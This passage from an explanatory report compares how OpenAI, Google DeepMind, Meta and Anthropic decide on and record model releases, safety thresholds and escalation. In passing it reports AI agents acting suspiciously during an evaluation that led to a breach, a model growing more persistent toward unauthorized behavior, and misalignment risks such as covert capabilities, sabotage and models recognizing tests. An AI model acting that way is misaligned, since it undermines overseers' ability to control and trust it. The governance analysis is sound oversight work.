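The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, but this control is weaker because mostly the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. The other members of the SSC therefore helped direct the company they oversaw.

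Kolter's position is different because the California terms bar the SSC's chair from the corporation's board. He can still attend all its board and committee meetings, and he must receive the information directors regularly receive and anything else they are given about AI safety and security. This means he can hear about a plan he may have to object to while the directors are still discussing it.

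The attorneys general also wanted a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets a minimum of two such directors, including the chair of the SSC, within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named the second one, with a deadline in late October. OpenAI had appointed two directors in July, but it put each of them on both boards.

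The committee may also lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the corporation. If the committee does lack staff, that is a serious weakness, because a committee that cannot examine a technical report itself has to rely on the people who wrote it.

If the SSC is short of staff, its parent board at the nonprofit probably has the power to fix that. Under the California terms, the corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, including access to advanced research. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

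The SSC's powers are harder to remove than those Anthropic's trust holds only under a company policy. OpenAI and California's attorney general must both consent in writing to end the memorandum, and a court in San Francisco resolves disputes about it. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. The notice requirement doesn't let the attorney general block a change, but the memorandum also includes a promise that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. The attorney general could use that promise to challenge an attempt to take the power away.

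### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's Appendix B for details on deployment decisions, so it does not create a separate chain of command.

OpenAI divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its board oversees "systemic risk", the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from such models.

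The extent of this Irish board's power is unclear. OpenAI does not list a power to approve or block a release. The directors presumably have the ordinary legal authority to decide what their company offers in Europe, but the parent company could normally replace them.

Changing the Frontier Governance Framework involves more people than changing the Preparedness Framework. The SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leaders may propose updates. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates are required.

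OpenAI presents material updates to the SSC and to the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The framework does not require either body to approve an update, or require OpenAI to present an update before it takes effect. The SSC's contract with the corporation might still allow it to insist on approving an update.

California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, but only the Preparedness Framework makes the SAG responsible for threat models, threshold findings and the adequacy of safeguards. The campaign Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI may be less committed to the duties it left out of the newer framework. This is a fair worry, although that framework does require a written justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by the SAG's recommendations. A court might have to decide whether the reference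 to Appendix B makes any of the appendix enforceable.

### Has the committee ever delayed a release?

Kolter says the SSC has formally requested a delay twice. When the restructuring went through, the public did not know whether the committee had ever used its power to delay a model. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that under the terms of the deal the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role".

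Kolter gave this testimony on May 12, 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. Kolter said that besides making the two formal requests, the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than receive briefings. His mention of a "final review" indicates that the committee examines at least some models before release. The testimony considerably weakens Weissman's objection, although the delays may have happened before or after he raised it.

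The campaign could not establish from the testimony when or why the committee used its authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether a delay lasted two days or two months. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept. Nobody has yet seen what happens when the SSC orders a halt and the chief executive refuses.

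The SSC's role in the main events of 2026 is even harder to establish. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the evaluation that later led to the breach, and advised that stopping it "was not required". A committee that reviews models shortly before their release may never hear about a decision like that.

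In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In its announcements that month about the slowdown and GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI did not name either the SAG or the SSC as the decision-maker. On September 3 it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. The Preparedness Framework contained no finished standard for safeguards at that level, so whoever approved the release had to judge both what the standard should be and whether Astra met it.

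Later that month OpenAI delayed a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Staff concerns can therefore delay a release at OpenAI, but her explanation leaves unclear whether the SAG recommended the delay, Altman chose it or the SSC required it.

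## Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI?

At Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The laboratory's safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires the Chief AI Officer to approve a model before the company deploys it.

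Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks, which METR lists as Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (which shares its name with one of OpenAI's), Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The comparison below covers only Google and Meta, so it does not show who decides at the other three companies.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
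| Who finds that a model has crossed a threshold? | Not named | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Who approves the response? | "The appropriate governance function" accepts or rejects the remaining risk | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Who can stop a release? | The governance function and the Launch Review forum, which may be the same body | Chief AI Officer |
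| Who learns of the decision afterwards? | No general rule; government authorities in some serious cases | The public, through a report on each release |

### What Google's framework requires

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a lower set, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model that reaches either kind goes through four steps:

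1. Google tests the model and finds that it has reached the level. The framework attributes this finding to "we", with help from internal and external experts "as needed".
2. Staff develop safeguards and assess the risk that remains. If the model has reached a Critical level, they also write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
3. The governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
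4. If staff later make material changes to the safety case, they submit it to the governance function again.

The third step gives the governance function the power of approval, because Google commits to release such a model only after that function has accepted the risk. The same rule covers some "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using a model to automate AI research.

But outsiders cannot tell who holds this power. In the framework's three-sentence section on governance, Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but it does not say who is responsible for what. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a staff member at the research organization GovAI, criticizes Google for not explaining who can block a deployment, how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree.

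The same writer thinks the new version is better overall. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google does not seem to have written a separate framework for regulators, which the writer tentatively welcomes. That makes Google's rules easier to follow, but it also means there is probably no second framework that might contain the missing names.

### Decisions that come before the governance function

Several smaller decisions affect whether a model reaches the governance function at all, and how hard a case its staff have to make.

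When Google updates a model, it repeats the full assessment only if two conditions hold. The new version must have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and Google must believe the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The second condition requires someone to judge the risk before it is fully assessed.

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical levels, to warn it that a model may soon reach one. When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff prepare a response plan. If they conclude that the model is still far from the Critical level and that its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original test turned out to be too easy, but it lets the staff who respond to an alert change the threshold that triggered it, and the current framework does not require anyone in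 particular to approve their plan.

Google may skip the full assessment before privately releasing a model to a few trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk. The function can accept the risk even if the model has reached a threshold.

Google also allows marginal risk analysis, in which staff consider what competitors already offer when they assess the risk of misuse. Under Google's framework, the ordinary governance function can accept this argument without the further approvals that Anthropic's framework sometimes requires or the special conditions that OpenAI's sets.

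### The councils that Google used to name

Google was more open about these bodies in early 2025. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind said that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. It gave three examples:

- the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council
- the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council
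- the Google Trust & Compliance Council

The first two belong to the laboratory. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page that predates the company's August 2026 reorganization, Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council. Legg co-founded DeepMind and is its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. The council deals with extreme risks from powerful future systems. Version 2.0 also assigned it to periodically review how the company carried out the framework.

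The Responsibility and Safety Council is older and has a broader job. It evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's general rules for its work on AI. Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, co-chaired the council. The page lists no other members of either council.

The Trust & Compliance Council, as its name indicates, belongs to Google as a whole. Its place on the list suggests that the parent company's compliance staff, as well as the laboratory, could deal with a dangerous model. But Google introduced the three names with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so any one of the councils, or a body not on the list, could approve a plan alone. Google did not rank the councils or explain what would happen if they disagreed.

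It is also unclear how much power the Responsibility and Safety Council had in practice. The web page describes it as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams, while version 2.0 listed it among the bodies that could approve a response plan. A council can both advise teams and approve their plans, but a team used to its advice may not expect it to refuse approval.

The people who led the councils also helped write the rules. Google credits King with co-leading work on version 2.0 and lists Ibrahim and Legg as contributors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer similarly proposes changes to the company's policy and then interprets it.

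Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had no governance section. Under that version, Google could release a model that had reached a Critical level only after "the appropriate governance function" found its safety case adequate. Google restored a governance section in April 2026 but left the councils out.

The committees may still do the same work. Leaving out their names lets Google reorganize them without rewriting its framework, but outsiders can't tell when a reorganization has moved the power to approve a release. Under version 2.0, they could at least have asked whether the AGI Safety Council had seen a particular response plan.

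### The Launch Review forum

Google's February 2026 progress report on responsible AI contains the clearest public statement about who approves a release. In it, Google says that DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". The report does not describe the forum's members, its chair or how it settles disagreements.

The forum is probably the "governance function" for releases, or part of it. Google published the report two months before the current framework, and both documents describe a body that must give its approval before a release, but neither links the two. The report's account of Google's governance forums also omits the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, so it is unclear whether either council can overrule the forum or only advise it.

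After the forum approves a model, Google separately reviews the applications it builds with that model, through central expert reviews and several forums for particular kinds of application. Google could therefore reject a new feature even though the underlying model had passed. This second review is less useful against the dangers the framework covers, since a model that could help someone make a weapon may be dangerous wherever people can use it.

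Google has another senior group, the AGI Futures Council, made up of top Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The council gives "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its members could influence almost any decision at Google, but the council's stated role is to advise, and Google does not give it a part in individual releases.

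### Who runs Google DeepMind now

In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) writes in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as senior vice president and now oversees the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

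Google's framework gives none of these three people a formal role, so the change did not require a new version. The change probably still matters, because the laboratory no longer has its own chief executive, and a dispute that its managers cannot settle would presumably go to Pichai, who is responsible for the whole company's results. Kavukcuoglu also took over while Google was facing delayed models and growing pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule.

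A few weeks later, Google moved some of the people who supply the evidence for these decisions. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was transferring an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. Among other things, the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal account. Some members feared losing access to Gemini's developers. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would better enable them to inform the safety of its models.

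The transfer might not change who sits on the Launch Review forum, but it could leave the forum less informed when it decides if the testers hear less about how a model works and so ask the wrong questions.

### Meta's two officers

Meta published the second version of its framework on April 8, 2026, according to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026). The second version assigns most decisions to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom the Chief AI Officer supervises.

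The two officers first classify the risk the model would pose without safeguards as critical, high, or moderate or lower. Meta can deploy a model in the lowest class without specific safeguards against the catastrophes the framework covers. A model in either higher class needs safeguards that reduce its risk to the lowest class before Meta deploys it.

Staff then assess the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Research or product teams review this assessment, and then the Chief AI Officer or the Director can ask for more tests, require better safeguards or approve the model for deployment.

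By itself, this rule would let the Director approve a release alone, but Meta also writes in its section on accountability that deployment happens "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The two passages are consistent only if every release needs the Chief AI Officer's consent.

The Director cannot veto a release. If the Director wants another month of tests and the Chief AI Officer does not, the Chief AI Officer can still approve the model, because the first passage requires approval from only one of them. If their positions are reversed, the model has to wait. At Anthropic, by contrast, a release needs approval from both the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive.

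The Director has a stronger position at the start, because Meta says that the Chief AI Officer "and" the Director assign the risk class. On a literal reading, the Director could keep a model subject to the stricter safeguards by refusing to call it moderate. That would take some courage, because the Chief AI Officer is the Director's supervisor and controls the budget, though Meta requires the Chief AI Officer to give the Director enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk assessment.

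Meta has other checks, but they are less specific. A company-wide risk review must verify before any launch that safeguards are in place. An internal governance team periodically examines how the company manages risk. The board of directors oversees "product and regulatory compliance", a general duty that gives board members no stated role in approving a particular model. The Director is also responsible for updating the framework, and Meta's governance rules do not require the board to approve the updates.

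Meta promises to publish a preparedness report with each closed or open release. The report must explain why Meta decided to deploy the model and describe the internal process that led to the recommendation to deploy it. But Meta may try the model on a limited percentage of its users before a broad release. On a service with a billion users, a trial on 1% would reach 10 million people before the full report came out.

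### A named officer or an unnamed committee

Meta's system makes it easier to hold someone responsible if a model causes serious harm, because it is clear which executive accepted the risk. But that executive presumably also wants Meta to have competitive models, and no one else has to approve the release. OpenAI similarly lets its chief executive or a designate decide, but it also has a committee of directors with an explicit power to halt a release.

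Google's system may be the better restraint, since an executive in a hurry might find it harder to persuade a committee than to decide alone. That depends on details missing from Google's framework, such as whether the forum's members can outvote the executive responsible for Gemini. If they all report to that executive, he or she could in effect still decide alone.

If Meta had built Heron, the imaginary model whose study of 40 volunteers gave an unclear result, the Director could insist on a higher risk class, and the Chief AI Officer would later have to decide whether the filter was good enough. At Google, staff would decide whether Heron had reached the threshold. If they concluded that it had not, its risk would count as acceptable under the framework, and the governance function would not have to look at the study.

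## How is a finding about a threshold or a safeguard reached and recorded?

OpenAI and Anthropic follow roughly the same process. Staff test a model, experts interpret the results, and a small team drafts a report that colleagues criticize. The people with the power to approve then make the formal finding, and the company publishes some of the reasoning. The two companies record their findings in different documents.

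| Document | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report (OpenAI) | Test results for a model, with anything that affects how to interpret them | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG); other employees can ask for a summary |
| Safeguards Report (OpenAI) | The ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the remaining risk | The SAG; other employees can ask for a summary |
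| Risk Report (Anthropic) | The risks and benefits of the company's models, and the case for going ahead | Selected employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; the public gets a redacted version |
| System card (both) | Test results and findings for a newly released model | The public |

### From test results to an approved finding

Testers first have to find out what a model can do at its best. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, using the most powerful settings and the best available tools. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It had noted these gaps in an internal report and believed the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low.

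Experts then decide what the results mean, often without a score that would settle the question. In November 2026, Anthropic gave experts 16 hours to work on difficult scientific tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2 to judge whether the model could help create novel biological weapons. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

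A Risk Report turns such results into an argument. In August 2026, Anthropic based its argument about misalignment (the risk that models act against human intentions) on eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also listed four limitations, one of which was that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. This format lets critics attack one claim without having to rebut the whole report.

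Companies usually keep internal criticism private, but Anthropic published some in October 2025. A practice report on misalignment by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic released it with one review by two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and another by METR. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decisions and reasons, but promises employees only a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

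After the executives described earlier give their approval, the company decides what to publish. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact or summarize this information to protect intellectual property or safety.

The final judgment can be much shorter than the evidence behind it. In Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the section that weighs the risks against the benefits takes up less than a page. It begins on page 91, as do the next section and the appendices, and much of the reasoning is in the previous 90 pages.

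A published report can also change. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, then wrote a second review covering the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. It advised readers to use the original review, which assessed the version it first received. Someone who read only the revised report could not tell how strong the case was when Anthropic first relied on it.

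### Two burdens of proof

When the evidence is unclear, the finding depends on the company's default assumption. The company can treat a model as below a threshold unless the evidence shows otherwise, or as having crossed it unless the evidence rules that out.

Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, shows how much this choice matters. Seven of the 20 volunteers who used Heron succeeded, compared with four of the 20 who had only the internet. If Heron made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about 24% of the time, so the study is weak evidence that Heron is dangerous.

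It is also weak evidence that Heron is safe. A rough 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 12 percentage points worse to 42 points better. Heron might do nothing, or it might raise a novice's chance of success from 20% to about 60%. With a result this uncertain, Heron is treated as below the threshold if someone must prove that it has crossed, but gets the stronger safeguards if someone must rule that out. A bigger study would help, but halving the width of the interval would take about 160 volunteers instead of 40.

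Requiring the company to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is safer, but it leads to more false alarms, and filters that block weapons research also block some legitimate biology. If this requirement were applied strictly, every capable model would count as having crossed, because no test can rule out every danger, so the company still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

OpenAI writes that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It does not promise to do this every time, so its decision-makers can choose the burden of proof separately for each model.

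Anthropic faced the same choice with Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2. In a test of how well it could run an influence campaign, a version trained without the usual refusals scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Those are good reasons to distrust the test, but they would also apply to a reassuring score.

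### Two precautionary findings in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model needed them. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. According to the system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic judged that it could rule out the ASL-3 threshold for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

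The policy then in force required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that it had not. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), had the final decision.

Caution was easier because Anthropic had been preparing. In October 2024, it had described plans for real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring to catch what the filters missed, and quick fixes when someone got around them. A company that has already built its safeguards loses much less by treating a threshold as crossed than one that would have to stop and build them.

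On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed the security part of ASL-3. The standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and protecting a model from a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard. But the change made it easier to find the new model's safeguards sufficient.

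OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under OpenAI's framework, the final decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he designated.

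Both companies released their products with the stronger safeguards, so neither had to choose between caution and a launch. These cases are encouraging, but we can't tell from them whether either company would accept the same burden of proof if it meant delaying a model for months.

A company can also find the safeguards on its public product sufficient but leave another route to the model unprotected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

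### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If it had, the company would have had to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misalignment and explaining how it had reduced them.

The tests were no longer much help because Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The company then used the finding that Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job to argue that the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low.

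People who work with a model every day may know its weaknesses better than anyone could learn from a benchmark. But the survey covered only 16 people, all of whom worked for a company that wanted to release the model. The finding about the model's abilities and the broader finding about risk both depended on this survey.

Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

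Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed for Opus 4 because of doubts about biology. With Opus 4.6, it found that the model had not crossed the threshold and published extra analysis instead. This sensibly made less depend on a subjective finding, but it left unclear how much doubt would have changed the finding.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed particular thresholds and more on the overall risk. This lets the company consider evidence that fits no threshold. It also makes it harder for outsiders to argue that Anthropic should have acted on a particular result.

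### When the wording decides the result

In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over GPT-5.3-Codex, specifically whether a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment even if it lacks long-range autonomy.

The rule requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", so the dispute was also about how OpenAI used the model internally. Two other passages in the framework are relevant to who was right.

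The first, an entry on long-range autonomy, calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any main risk category. The critics could point out that this sentence doesn't mention autonomy as a condition. OpenAI could answer that the entry applies only to models with long-range autonomy because that is its subject, and that the framework lists the report as a "potential response".

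The second passage is worse for OpenAI. It lists arguments that staff can make in a Safeguards Report to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and the first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that staff should make this argument in the report, where the SAG can assess it. OpenAI instead treated the lack of autonomy as a reason the safeguards were not required.

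OpenAI may still have been right about the model, but a Safeguards Report would have had to include evidence that the model lacked autonomy, along with any notable limitations of that evidence.

OpenAI's framework does not say who settles unclear wording like this, whereas Anthropic gives that job to its RSO. OpenAI in effect interpreted its own rule when it answered the complaint. Because the Midas Project alleged a breach of California's AI safety law, the state's attorney general could in principle have argued for a different reading in court.

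A company can also settle whether a model meets a threshold by changing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build them. Since May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that its models may significantly increase such people's abilities but do not meet the new threshold.

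Under the old wording, that would have been close to an admission that the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason for the change was to track the danger more closely, and the old phrase "significantly help" was vague. But anyone comparing findings from before and after May needs to know that both the rule and the models changed.

The new wording also takes a lot of work to test. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic's finding depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labor. The newest automated test for this threshold that the group knew of dated from May 28.

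### November 2026: a threshold met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Only seven weeks earlier it had reported that its measures did not show this, and its public position changed several times in between:

- In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two.
- On September 22, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI.
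- On October 26, it warned investors in its first prospectus that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it amended the prospectus to admit that this had already happened to it in the past. It added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
- On November 9, it released Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
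- On November 10, it amended the prospectus again and announced that it had met the threshold.

According to the last amendment, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based its determination on its overall pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of the models it already had.

The system card and the prospectus can both be right, because there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. This also applies to Fable 5.2, the version for general use, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

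The other way to meet the threshold, described in the first section, is for the pace of progress to double across successive models, with automation as a plausible cause. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even more acceleration. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so the threshold can be met before any of its models has shown one.

#### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

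The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

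METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view.

The finding depends on the burden of proof. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's later estimate that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, nobody can prove a doubling or rule one out, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

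Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, read the same public evidence and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She argued that METR had found about a doubling and that AI was a plausible cause. Mowshowitz also rejected the finding in the Mythos 5.2 system card, which Anthropic published four days after METR's report.

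The policy's wording partly supports them. Automation need only be a *plausible* cause, but the company must observe or expect the doubling. So someone who thinks a doubling is merely possible could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had not met the threshold. By November 10, Anthropic no longer needed to settle what had happened in July, because it expected a doubling anyway.

#### Why expectations help, and why they are hard to check

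Anthropic had a good reason to take its expectations into account. It told investors that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". A benchmark score measures a finished model, so by the time scores start to rise faster, the research behind the increase is already done. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it might have made the finding only after the acceleration the threshold was meant to warn of.

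The drawback is that outsiders can't check the finding. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't share them because of Anthropic's redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a real risk if the evidence describes how to do research faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

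Anthropic also recorded the finding in an unusual place, a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be held legally liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be accurate. But the prospectus was written for investors, and it gave only a brief basis for the finding and attributed it to "we", without naming the people who made it.

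#### What the finding triggered

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to take several steps once it meets this threshold:

- Record critical AI development activity, and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behavior by people or AI systems inside the company. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything".
- Pursue ambitious research on security.
- Assess its models systematically for misalignment, by examining their internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behavior.
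- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its established bug bounty programs combined.
- Describe its progress in Risk Reports, subject to external review.

These are mostly goals for research and monitoring, so Anthropic could make the finding without having to stop training or releasing models. The policy also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

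Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it disclosed the finding. It had already told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), it was considering updating its policy to preserve human control. On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models, a step that was not among the plans tied to the threshold.

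## What must be reported upward or to government, and how fast?

Managers at frontier AI companies usually have to tell a higher body what they decided, but only occasionally have to ask it first. The companies set themselves loose deadlines. Anthropic's executives must inform the board "promptly" after they approve a Risk Report, and OpenAI has published no deadline for telling its directors about a safety incident.

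Governments set stricter reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice have two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### Asking a board and telling it

Escalation passes a decision to a higher body and puts the action on hold until that body decides, whereas notification only requires telling that body about the decision. At Anthropic, management must escalate a Risk Report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the case for going ahead, but it only notifies them of other reports.

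Whether the board must approve a release or vote to stop it can decide the outcome, even if no director changes their mind. Suppose that three of a company's seven directors oppose a release, two support it, and two abstain because they have not had time to read the report. If the release needs approval from a majority of the board, it fails with only two votes in favor. If management has already approved the release and the board needs a majority to reverse that decision, the release goes ahead, because only three directors vote to stop it.

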